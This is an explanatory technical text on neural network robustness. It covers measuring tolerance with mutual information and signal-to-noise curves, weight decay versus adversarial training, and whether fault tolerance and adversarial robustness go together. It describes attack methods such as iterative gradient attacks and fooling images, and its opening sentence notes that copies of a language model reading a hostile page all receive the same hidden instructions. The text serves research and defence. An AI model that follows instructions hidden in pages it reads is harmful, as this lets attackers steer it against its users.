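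Voting between copies has the same limitation here as in the 10,000-input unit. Three copies of one language model that read the same hostile page all receive the same hidden instructions. Three different models help only if the page misleads no more than one of them.

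## Measuring tolerance by the information that survives

Galloway and colleagues proposed a measure that covers which wrong answers a network gives and what happens when the attack is stronger, neither of which robust accuracy at a single ε shows. They modelled it on the way engineers test for internal damage.

In those tests, engineers inject faults of increasing severity and plot the network's performance. At a 2018 workshop on machine learning security in Montreal, Galloway and colleagues argued that designers should test the input in the same way, because it is a source of external faults. Many applications need predictable behaviour for every input a network may receive, including inputs far from any test image. A tolerant network should get worse gradually as an input fault grows, for many kinds of fault. Galloway and colleagues plotted performance as mutual information as well as accuracy.

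### Mutual information

Let Y be the true label of an image and T the network's prediction. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the prediction, measured in bits. If there are ten equally common classes, H(Y) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. H(Y|T) is the average uncertainty that remains once the prediction is known. The mutual information is the difference:

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

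If the network is always right, no uncertainty about the labels remains and I(T;Y) is 3.32 bits. If it guesses at random, its predictions are independent of the labels and I(T;Y) is zero.

Now suppose the network calls every 0 a 1, every 1 a 2, and so on, and calls every 9 a 0. Its accuracy is zero, but anyone who knows the rule can recover the true label by going back one digit, so I(T;Y) is again 3.32 bits.

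If the network is always wrong but spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, a prediction of 4 rules out only the label 4. The other nine remain equally likely, so H(Y|T) is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and I(T;Y) is 0.15 bits.

| Predictions for ten equally common classes | Accuracy | I(T;Y) in bits |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 100% | 3.32 |
| Half right, half shifted by one | 50% | 2.32 |
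| Half right, half spread over the nine wrong classes | 50% | 0.74 |
| Random guesses | 10% | 0 |
| All spread over the nine wrong classes | 0% | 0.15 |
| All shifted by one | 0% | 3.32 |

The two rows at 50% accuracy differ by more than 1.5 bits, which accuracy alone would not reveal. Both rows assume that the errors affect every class equally. A network that is always wrong can also convey more information than one that guesses, because its answer rules out one class.

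### The signal-to-noise scale

The horizontal axis shows the strength of the fault. For an image x and a change δ, Galloway and colleagues defined the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB) as

SNR = 20 log₁₀(1 + ‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂)

A larger change gives a lower ratio. Unlike the usual formula, this one adds 1 to the fraction. This makes little difference when the change is small, but it keeps the result above zero however large the change becomes.

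| Size of the change relative to the image | SNR |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | 40.1 dB |
| 1/10 | 20.8 dB |
| Equal | 6.0 dB |
| 10 times | 0.8 dB |

Image preprocessing also affects the ratio. Adding the same brightness to every pixel makes ‖x‖₂ larger without making the picture clearer. Galloway and colleagues therefore subtracted each image's average brightness and scaled the pixel values to a variance of 1. On that scale, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a ratio of 20.8 dB.

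The scale puts random noise and deliberate attacks on the same axis. It does not suit rotations, which change many pixel values but leave the picture easy to recognise, so Galloway and colleagues measured rotations by their angle. They measured attacks that bend the image by the largest displacement.

### The experiment on house numbers

The experiment compared two versions of a four-layer network with about 181,000 parameters, one trained with weight decay and the other without. The task was to recognise the central digit in photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Weight decay penalises squared weights, and the same kind of penalty helped other networks withstand stuck units.

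The tests used 1,000 random images from the SVHN test set and several kinds of fault:

- random noise in every pixel
- the basic iterative method, an attack that repeatedly changes the image in small steps along the gradient
- rotations of up to 30 degrees
- smooth deformations designed to cause a wrong answer
- "fooling images", which start as noise and change until the network confidently reports a digit

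The iterative attack had three versions. One aimed for any wrong answer, and another aimed for each possible wrong answer. The "one-target" version aimed to shift every label by one, as in the example above.

| | With weight decay | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90% | 94% |
| Information on unaltered images | 2.50 bits | 2.75 bits |
| Largest drop in the one-target attack | about 0.50 bits | about 0.75 bits |

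In the one-target attack, accuracy fell to zero, while the information fell and then rose to its maximum. Both the fall and the rise were more gradual with weight decay. Galloway and colleagues took the more gradual changes and the smaller drop as signs of better tolerance.

The size of the drop is weak evidence of tolerance. Subtracting it from the starting value leaves about 2.0 bits for both networks, so the network without weight decay fell further only because it started higher. The drop is also limited, even for a very fragile network. If a perfect ten-class network switches the same share of images in every class to the next label, the information falls by at most one bit, when half have switched. The attack strength at which the information falls, and how quickly it falls, are better guides to tolerance.

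Both networks tolerated random noise better than any of the iterative attacks. As the attack that targeted every wrong answer grew stronger, the information fell to zero and then rose to about 0.2 bits for both networks. It reaches zero at an intermediate strength, where a network is still right about a tenth of the time, as if it were guessing. The final value is close to the 0.15 bits of a network that is always wrong and spreads its errors evenly.

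The difference between 0.15 and 0.2 might come from chance patterns in a small sample. If each of the 1,000 images had a single wrong label chosen at random, the estimate would be about 0.05 bits too high on average, which would bring it to 0.20. This is only a possible explanation, because Galloway and colleagues do not specify how many targets each image contributed to the calculation. Unequal class sizes do not explain the difference, since I(T;Y) equals H(T) − log₂ 9 when the errors for each digit are spread evenly over the other nine, and that is at most 0.15 bits. Whatever the cause of the difference, the plateau comes almost entirely from the fact that a wrong answer rules out one digit, so it is a poor measure of how well either network resists attack.

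The fooling images showed a clearer difference. Starting from the same level of noise, the attack produced recognisable digits for the network with weight decay, but for the other network it left most of the noise in place, with only some digits faintly visible. Each network then classified the images made for the other. The network without weight decay was fully confident about the clear digits. When the network with weight decay classified the noisy images, its top class led by only 28 percentage points on average.

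This is useful evidence that weight decay made the network depend more on the shapes of digits, but it comes from looking at pictures and measuring confidence. Mutual information could not have provided it, because an image that starts as noise has no true label, and I(T;Y) depends on which class the network picks, not on how confident it is.

### Full information and no right answers

When the one-target attack was strong enough, accuracy was zero and the information was at its maximum. Galloway and colleagues concluded that the predictions were "in fact correct", because the attack had turned each picture into a legitimate example of the target class. If this inference were sound, the curve would reduce the need for people to judge whether an altered picture still shows its original digit, a task they considered slow and subjective.

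The measure does not support the inference, because mutual information stays the same if someone renames all the predictions consistently. If a technician connected a network's ten outputs one place off, the network would get every digit wrong and still convey 3.32 bits, although no picture had changed.

A consistent attack with invisible changes would give the same result as the house-number test. In one version of their relabelling experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used a fixed rule to choose the wrong class for each slightly altered image, so all images of one class received the same wrong label. People still recognised the original class in the altered images. If the attack succeeded on every image, the information would be at its maximum and the accuracy would be zero.

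Ilyas and colleagues would say that the altered images contain real but fragile features of the new class. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes instead that the attack moves all cat pictures a short distance across the network's decision boundary. On either account, a person still sees a cat, and the regularity that raises the mutual information comes from how the network divides up its inputs.

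If the signal-to-noise ratio shows that the information reaches its maximum only after very large changes, the pictures may well contain new digits, but if tiny changes are enough, the network is probably fragile. The ratio cannot settle the matter, because two changes of the same L2 size can look very different. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a set of pictures at equal distances from one original, some nearly identical to it and others badly distorted.

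Galloway and colleagues inspected the targeted examples they displayed and reported that a person would probably agree with the new label in almost all of them. They described one deformed 8 as a legitimate 6. Their conclusion may therefore be right for those images, but the evidence for it is their own judgement, which they did not test on other people, and not the value of I(T;Y).

### Weight decay and adversarial training

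The house-number experiment used one small network, one set of images and one strength of weight decay, and it did not include an adversarially trained network. On the network without weight decay, the attacks' gradients vanished before the signal-to-noise ratio reached zero, so that part of the comparison is incomplete.

Lost gradients can make a network look stronger than it is, because the attack uses them to find which way to change the image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found that seven depended on this effect. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. In the house-number test, the effect would have made the network without weight decay look stronger, so it does not explain why weight decay looked better.

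Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, had already made the missing comparison, though with accuracy curves. They also explained why weight decay might help. Dividing all the weights of a linear classifier by ten does not move its boundary, so small weights are no protection in themselves. They do change what the classifier learns. For a correctly classified example at distance d from the boundary, a common training error is

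error = ln(1 + e^(−‖w‖₂ × d))

If d is 1 and ‖w‖₂ is 10, the error is about 0.00005, and the example has almost no effect on training. If ‖w‖₂ is 1, the error is 0.31, and the example still influences where the boundary goes. With weight decay, typical examples therefore influence the boundary as well as those close to it. Adversarial training instead replaces d with d − ε, as if every example were closer to the boundary by ε. If ε is larger than most of the distances, nearly all the examples count as mistakes and training can fail.

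They first tested this on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. On the same task, an attack by Goodfellow and colleagues had produced a 99% error rate. Weight decay, with starting weights taken from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, lowered the error rate under attack to 59%, while errors on unaltered digits rose from 1.6% to about 4%. Adversarial training lowered the error rate under the same attack to 29%, but setting a small number of well-chosen pixels to their maximum reduced that classifier's accuracy to chance. The classifier with weight decay withstood both attacks reasonably well.

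One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared a small network that used weight decay with an adversarially trained network about 250 times its size. The large network was more accurate when each pixel could change only slightly, and the small one was more accurate when the limit on each pixel's change exceeded 40/255. That lead has little practical value, because the small network's accuracy had already fallen to around 15% at a limit of 16/255.

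The small network had a more useful advantage when the test swapped pixel values at random. With 26% of the values swapped, it was right 63.1% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the adversarially trained network and 15.4% for an ordinary network of the large design. This is good evidence that protection against one kind of input fault may not carry over to another. It is weaker evidence that weight decay itself helped, because the small network and the adversarially trained one also differed in size and design.

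Later work supports a more modest role for weight decay. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compared weight decay strengths in networks that were about equally accurate on unaltered images. In adversarial training, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ made networks more robust than 1 × 10⁻⁴ or 2 × 10⁻⁴ did. This held even when the researchers lowered the learning rate (the size of the training steps) earlier in the runs with weaker decay, just before overfitting began. Robustness was also sensitive to weight decay in ordinary training. These results suggest that weight decay is worth tuning, but they do not show that it can replace adversarial training.

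### The test set attack

Weight decay reduced the house-number network's accuracy by four percentage points. Gilmer and colleagues had recently argued that any such loss makes a system less secure. In their "test set attack", the attacker submits unmodified images until the network gets one wrong. This takes about 17 attempts on average at 94% accuracy, and 10 at 90%.

Galloway and colleagues replied that designers know the test accuracy in advance, so they can tell users about it, improve it by collecting more data, or decide the network is not good enough to use. Adversarial examples are more worrying because they make a network fail on inputs where its designers expected it to work. Galloway and colleagues added that a high test score can be misleading, citing research in which accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points on new images from the same source as the original test.

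The reply is a good answer to the claim that test accuracy matters more than anything else, but it does not address the attack. Even if we know that a network gets 10% of ordinary images wrong, an attacker can still submit those images. The extra errors matter if a single wrong answer is enough to open a door.

Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with his colleagues in a separate part of their paper. He pointed out that some errors are much easier to exploit than others, because an attacker can find them reliably or reuse them against other networks. He suggested weighting accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attacks are likely. For example, if a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 4 percentage points and raises it under attack by 20, it reduces the total number of errors only if more than one input in six is an attack. This calculation is sensible if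 all errors are equally harmful, but it requires an estimate of how often attackers will appear.

### Current evaluation practice

Researchers now usually test a defence with AutoAttack at one fixed ε. To spot attacks that were too weak, Gilmer and colleagues recommend checking for hardness inversion, in which a network appears more robust against an attacker with more freedom. For instance, an attacker who will accept any wrong answer should succeed at least as often as one who needs a particular wrong answer. If the first attacker succeeds less often, the tests have missed successful attacks.

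Another drawback of a fixed ε is that two networks may rank differently at a different ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that varying ε moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the L2 ranking and all ten ImageNet models by at least two places in the L∞ ranking.

They recommend plotting robust accuracy at every ε. For each image, their method searches for the smallest change that misleads the network. Suppose the sizes of these changes for four images are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5. Robust accuracy is then 75% at ε = 0.4 and 25% at ε = 1. If another attack misleads the network on the last image with a change of 0.6, the estimate at ε = 1 drops to zero.

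Scionis and colleagues therefore run several attacks and keep the smallest successful change for each image. They tested their L2 combination on 13 defences that they had not used to choose the attacks. With a limit of 4,000 passes through the network, it did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of them. The resulting curve is an upper estimate of robustness, because an attack outside the collection might succeed with a smaller change. They also measured robustness in four norms, including L0, which counts the changed values.

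Other researchers have recommended testing changes that no norm describes well. Gilmer and colleagues took the leading defence for handwritten digits in 2018 and let an attacker alter the background freely while keeping the digit readable. The defence's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across the image also misled it, after a median of six attempts. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) recommends adding tests on images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise.

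These practices follow two parts of the 2018 proposal in that they cover the full range of fault strengths and a variety of faults. They may not derive from it, since Scionis and colleagues note that guidelines have long recommended complete curves. These evaluations still plot accuracy on the vertical axis.

Few other researchers seem to have adopted the plot of I(T;Y) against fault strength. The closest later use is in *Beckman Defense* (2023), which tabulates mutual information for unaltered and adversarial images and treats a higher value as a sign of better prediction. This can be reasonable when an attack spreads the wrong answers across many labels, but it would fail for an attack that shifts every predicted label by one, which would lower accuracy without changing the mutual information.

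Other work uses mutual information for different purposes. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) uses it to judge a network's internal representation of its input under the worst allowed change to that input. During training, *MIMIR* (2023) limits how much information such a representation keeps about an adversarial image. Neither compares the final prediction with the true label as an attack grows stronger.

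One likely reason researchers haven't adopted the measure is that they can get the same insight from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a network gives each answer for each true class. The matrix shows directly that a network mistakes 5s for 2s more often than for 1s, an example Galloway and colleagues used to argue for their measure. I(T;Y) reduces that table to one number that doesn't distinguish right answers from consistently wrong ones, so it is useful only alongside accuracy.

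## Whether tolerance to damage and tolerance to bad inputs go together

If a network that tolerates lost weights also tolerated altered inputs, engineers could train and test for both at once. The two may go together because a unit multiplies each weight by an input, and an error in either number can produce the same wrong product.

### Weight changes and input changes compared

If either a weight or its input is 20% too large, their product is 20% too large. For one unit and one example, any relative error in a weight therefore has the same effect as an equal relative error in its input. Losing a weight has the same effect as receiving a zero on that input, as from a dead pixel.

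For changes of any other kind, let uᵢ be the change to weight wᵢ and δᵢ the change to input xᵢ. The new sum is

Σ (wᵢ + uᵢ)(xᵢ + δᵢ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢδᵢ + Σ uᵢxᵢ + Σ uᵢδᵢ

The last term is tiny when both changes are small. In the two middle terms, large weights magnify an input change and large inputs magnify a weight change.

The unit with 10,000 inputs could lose any 49 weights, but failed when an attacker changed every pixel by 0.01. The attack on the inputs was so effective because it combined thousands of chosen changes, and the same approach works on weights. If the pixel values have an average size of 0.5, an attacker could also reverse the answer by changing every weight by just over 1% of its value, each in the harmful direction. The unit's tolerance to lost weights therefore doesn't show that weights are safer than inputs.

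A change to the first layer of weights can even reproduce an input attack exactly, for one example. If the altered input would shift the sum of hidden unit k by tₖ, the following change has the same effect on the original input:

change in the weight from input i to unit k = tₖxᵢ / Σⱼ xⱼ²

In the pump network, moving the readings from (1, 0.5) to (0.88, 0.66) lowers the first hidden unit's sum by 0.4 and raises the second's by 0.44. The formula changes the first unit's weights from (2, −1) to (1.68, −1.16) and the second's from (−1, 2) to about (−0.65, 2.18). With these weights, the true readings (1, 0.5) give s = −0.28 and a false alarm, as in the attack.

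The damaged weights also apply to every other reading. Suppose (0.8, 0.6) is a genuine alarm, for which the undamaged network gives s = −0.3. To hide it, an attacker can move the readings the opposite way, to (0.92, 0.44), which gives s = 0.98 and the report "normal". The damaged weights instead lower s to −1.43, making the alarm more certain. A single weight change could reproduce both attacks, but it would have to be about 12 times as large. Each unit has only two incoming weights, so in general no change to them could reproduce a third attack as well.

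*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes an input change as the worst case for one example and a weight change as the worst case for the whole model. A network can also use the same weight many times within a single example. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a convolutional network stores each filter once and applies it across the image, so a fault in one stored weight affects every place the network uses it.

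In a deep network, the two sensitivities have a factor in common. If gₖ is how steeply the final output depends on the sum of first-layer unit k, then

slope for the weight from input i to unit k = gₖxᵢ

slope for input i = Σₖ gₖwₖᵢ

Making every gₖ smaller reduces both. But the second formula adds contributions from different units, and these can cancel. Suppose we add two identical hidden units to the pump network, each computing x₁ + x₂, and connect them to the output with weights of 10 and −10. Their contributions always cancel, so the network responds to every input, altered or not, exactly as before. But if either connection fails, the sum for (1, 0.5) shifts by 15.

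Tolerance of altered inputs therefore does not guarantee tolerance of damage, and the 10,000-input unit shows that the reverse is not guaranteed either. Experiments can still show whether the two tend to occur together in trained networks.

### Training on noisy or adversarial inputs

In the early 1990s, Minnix studied the fault tolerance of backpropagation networks trained on noisy inputs. Murray and Edwards, who added noise to the weights, treated it as established that noise in the training data improves generalization.

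A short calculation shows why noisy inputs might also help a network survive damage. For a single linear unit with error e, independent noise of variance v on each input gives

average squared error = e² + v Σ wᵢ²

For the same unit, the penalty from relative weight noise is v Σ wᵢ²xᵢ². Input noise and weight noise both penalise large weights, but weight noise does so only where the input is active. Training on random input noise should therefore give some protection against small weight errors. Bernier et al. (2001), in *A Quantitative Study of Fault Tolerance, Noise Immunity, and Generalization Ability*, derived measures that predict how much a network's error will grow when its weights or inputs deviate. A designer can use them to choose between sets of weights before putting one on a chip.

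Adversarial training uses deliberately chosen changes to inputs, and its effect on fault tolerance seems different. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (Duddu, Pillai and colleagues, 2019) compares TRADES with ordinary training and with Tikhonov regularization, which penalises squared weights. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stability under attack. The table shows the results for a network with nine convolutional layers on CIFAR-10.

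| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 86.2% | 9.3 |
| Tikhonov | 89.2% | 82.2% | 7.0 |
| TRADES, changes up to 2/255 | 90.1% | 81.9% | 8.2 |
| TRADES, changes up to 4/255 | 91.0% | 80.1% | 11.0 |
| TRADES, changes up to 8/255 | 93.3% | 76.0% | 17.2 |

Duddu and colleagues mainly measured fault tolerance by the gap between training and test accuracy, taking a larger gap to mean less tolerance. From this they concluded that adversarial robustness and fault tolerance conflict. They had some grounds for the measure, because the regularized network in the companion paper, *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, tolerated faults much better than the overfitted one.

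But the gap is a poor substitute for injecting faults, because a network that guessed at random would have no gap. The results are also mixed, since the mildest adversarial training gave a smaller gap than ordinary training. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, TRADES gave only a slightly larger gap than ordinary training, 8.8 points against 8.6 in a fully connected network and 8.9 against 8.0 in a convolutional one.

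The one direct test by Duddu and colleagues is more persuasive. As they raised the share of parameters stuck at zero from 50% to 90%, the accuracy of the adversarially trained network fell by 26.93%, while that of the network with Tikhonov regularization fell by 1.14%. This is evidence that the adversarially trained network tolerated damage less well than the regularized one. But because the test did not include an ordinary network, it does not show whether adversarial training reduced fault tolerance or Tikhonov regularization increased it.

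They also studied differential privacy, which adds noise to the gradients during training so that the model reveals little about any individual in the data. In a convolutional network on FashionMNIST, the strictest privacy setting reduced the gap from 7.1 to 0.75 points but also lowered test accuracy from 89.9% to 76.1%. Duddu and colleagues concluded that privacy training improves fault tolerance, but they did not test this by damaging any of the private networks.

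*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) provides the missing comparison between adversarial and ordinary training, though only for small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The study tested the networks against adversarial changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and also set growing shares of their weights to zero, repeating each experiment five times. Adversarial training made the networks more robust to altered inputs but less tolerant of lost weights. Their accuracy started to fall at lower fault rates than that of ordinary networks, and the difference became clear above a 20% fault rate. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that adversarial training moves the decision boundary to where lost weights do more harm.

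### Training on altered weights

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method in the 2020 paper, adds a chosen weight change to adversarial training. Each training step works as follows:

1. Alter a batch of images to raise the network's error.
2. Find a small change to the weights that raises the average error on those altered images still further.
3. Calculate the training update for the network with both changes in place.
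4. Undo the weight change and keep the update.

The method limits the weight change in each layer to a fixed fraction of the layer's norm, typically 0.5% or 1%. Using the same absolute limit for every layer would make little sense, because in a network of rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the output unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised a network's accuracy at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7% under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. Much of this improvement came from preventing robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on new ones. Developers can also avoid this by stopping training early. At each network's best point during training, the improvement was only from 52.8% to 55.4%.

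When *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* raised the limit on the weight change to 2%, the loss became less sensitive to weight changes, but accuracy under attack fell. A network can therefore become more resistant to weight changes while becoming less resistant to attacks. These tests measured robustness to altered images, not to damage, so they do not show that AWP makes a network fault tolerant.

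The study also tested random weight changes, which are closer to accidental damage. Changes of up to 30% of the weights' norm barely improved accuracy under attack, and changes of 60% or more reduced it. This suggests that ordinary weight-noise training, which helped networks survive lost weights, would add little to adversarial training.

In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) examined the effect of size more closely by training the same type of network with weight changes from zero to eight times a standard limit. Small changes improved accuracy under attack and large ones reduced it, so they concluded that robustness to weight changes and adversarial robustness "are not mutually beneficial". They argued that a network that has to withstand large weight changes has less capacity left to withstand input changes. This is plausible, but the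 experiment varied only how hard the training was, and large weight changes may instead prevent a network from learning well.

Their method applies the weight change only to altered images that the network already handles fairly well. On CIFAR-10, its best accuracy under attack was 58.6%, compared with 55.5% for AWP and 52.3% for plain adversarial training. The improvement over AWP therefore came from applying weight changes more selectively, which would be surprising if greater tolerance of weight changes were the source of robustness.

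### Flat minima

When training ends, the weights are near a minimum of the training loss. Researchers call the minimum flat if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Flatness resembles tolerance of internal damage, although the changes used to assess it are usually small and spread over all the weights.

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured how much changing a network's weights raised its loss on attacked images. They tested many networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, using random weight changes of up to half of each layer's norm and changes of up to 0.075% chosen to raise the loss. The table shows some of their results, and lower is better in every column.

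| Addition to adversarial training | Error under attack, full training | Error under attack, early stopping | Rise in loss, random weight changes | Rise in loss, chosen weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 54.6% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Stronger weight decay | 58.1% | 54.8% | 0.50 | 3.93 |
| Weight clipping | 56.5% | 56.5% | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| AWP | 54.3% | 53.6% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

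Across all the networks, those with a lower loss under attack were also less sensitive to random weight changes, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was only 0.54 for chosen weight changes. This is some of the best evidence that the two kinds of tolerance can improve together, because both were measured on the same networks and the networks covered many training methods.

Part of the correlation may come from the measures themselves. A network that gives very confident wrong answers has a high loss, and its loss can also change a lot when the weights move. The results for weight clipping are another reason for caution. Stutz and colleagues had found in their experiments with low-voltage memory that clipping greatly reduced the harm from bit errors. Here it lowered the error under attack from 62.8% to 56.5%, mainly by limiting overfitting, but stopping training early without clipping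 lowered the error further, to 54.6%.

These measurements use the loss under attack, whereas an ordinary fault-tolerance test damages a network and then gives it unaltered inputs. In the flatness study, Stutz and colleagues warn against expecting flatness of the ordinary loss to correlate with adversarial robustness. An engineer therefore can't infer from a standard fault-injection test how the network will respond to an attacker.

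This also helps explain an apparent conflict with the tests in which adversarial training made networks less tolerant of zeroed weights. Those tests compared adversarially trained networks with other networks on ordinary images, whereas the flatness study mostly compared adversarially trained networks with one another on attacked images. Adversarial training could reduce tolerance of lost weights overall, while better regularization improves both kinds of tolerance among adversarially trained networks.

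### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for flat minima without altering any images. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced it to improve accuracy on new examples. SAM solves

minimise over w: the largest L(w + u) for any weight change u with ‖u‖₂ no larger than ρ

where L is the training loss and ρ sets the size of the change. In practice, SAM approximates the worst change with a single step along the gradient. The problem has the same form as adversarial training, with the change moved from the input to the weights.

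Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained with SAM withstood attacks better than ordinary networks, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images, whereas adversarial training reduces that accuracy. They attribute this difference to the strength of the changes each method makes during training, and support this with an analysis of a simplified model. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) also reports a notable improvement in robustness over standard training. These results support the idea that training against weight changes can help against input changes. However, Wei and colleagues recommend SAM as a less computationally demanding substitute for adversarial training only "under certain requirements".

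SAM's effect may depend on how many examples share each weight change. According to *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024), a single weight change for a whole batch brings no improvement in practice unless the batch is small. Developers can instead calculate a separate change for each part of the batch or for each example. With one change per example, SAM fits the weight change to that example, as an attacker fits an input change. This may bring SAM closer to adversarial training, though the paper's comparison was of accuracy on ordinary inputs, not robustness to attack.

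*SAMSON* (2022) applies sharpness-aware training to hardware whose weights vary slightly each time the device writes or reads them. The paper explicitly excludes adversarial examples. Researchers have used versions of sharpness-aware training against both weight faults and adversarial inputs, but if a network trained this way resists image attacks, that doesn't show it can tolerate stuck weights or flipped bits.

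### Disturbing weights and inputs together

A network in use may have damaged weights and receive a bad input at the same time. Suppose the pump network's weight from h₂ to the output drifts from −2 to −2.8, while an attacker moves the readings half as far as before, from (1, 0.5) to (0.94, 0.58).

| Disturbance | s | Report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | normal |
| Altered readings only | 0.36 | normal |
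| Drifted weight only | 0.60 | normal |
| Both | −0.22 | alarm |

The network passes each test separately and fails the combined one. The altered readings lower s by 0.64 and the drifted weight lowers it by 0.40, which together would leave s just below zero. The altered readings also increase h₂, so the drift in its weight lowers s by a further 0.18.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued that testing a network against changes to only its weights or only its inputs can give a false sense of security. They calculated limits on how much the loss can change when an attacker alters both, and used these limits to design a training penalty that improved robustness to joint changes. They believed theirs was the first work to consider simultaneous adversarial changes to weights and inputs. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) had already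 combined the two as a training method, but their paper treated the combination as a threat in itself.

A related paper, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), analyses weight changes alone. It examines how much they can reduce the margin between two classes and derives a separate loss function for training. The same team needed a different analysis for weights, which further suggests that methods for one problem don't transfer automatically to the other.

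### Evidence from large models

Research on large language models has mostly studied damage and bad inputs separately. *SANAI* (2026), for example, tested models with up to 13 billion parameters under random bit errors. Without protection, the models collapsed at every error rate tested. With an error-correcting code embedded in the weights, perplexity stayed close to normal up to an error rate of 6%. For three larger models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B, perplexity was unchanged to two decimal places even at 8%.

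Correcting the stored weights gives strong protection against damage, but not against misleading prompts. No study seems to have measured both tolerance of damaged weights and resistance to adversarial inputs in the same large language model.

Even for smaller networks, the literature is uneven. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) notes that many researchers have studied corrupted inputs but few have studied random noise in the weights. The paper probably understates the older work, since Murray and Edwards trained networks with weight noise in the 1990s. Still, the imbalance in recent research helps explain why so few studies compare the two directly.

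### Which claims hold up

The evidence supports a partly shared cause for tolerance to damage and tolerance to bad inputs. If a network's output depends steeply on the sums inside it, errors in either the weights or the inputs grow on their way to the output. But each kind of tolerance also depends on factors that matter less for the other. For example, tolerance to damage depends more on whether large contributions cancel, and tolerance to bad inputs depends more on whether an attacker can tailor a change to each input.

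There is moderate evidence that one training method can improve tolerance to both damaged weights and adversarial inputs. AWP and weight clipping made adversarially trained image classifiers less sensitive to random weight changes and more accurate under attack at the end of training, though early stopping accounts for much of the gain in accuracy. SAM improved adversarial robustness without training on altered images. Adversarial training itself is a poor candidate because direct tests with zeroed weights suggest it may reduce tolerance to damage. Those tests used small networks, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in larger ones.

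Tolerance to damage does not guarantee tolerance to bad inputs, or vice versa. The pump network with two cancelling units is a counterexample in one direction, and error-correcting memory is one in the other. An engineer who needs both kinds of tolerance has to test the network with injected faults, with adversarial inputs, and with both at once.
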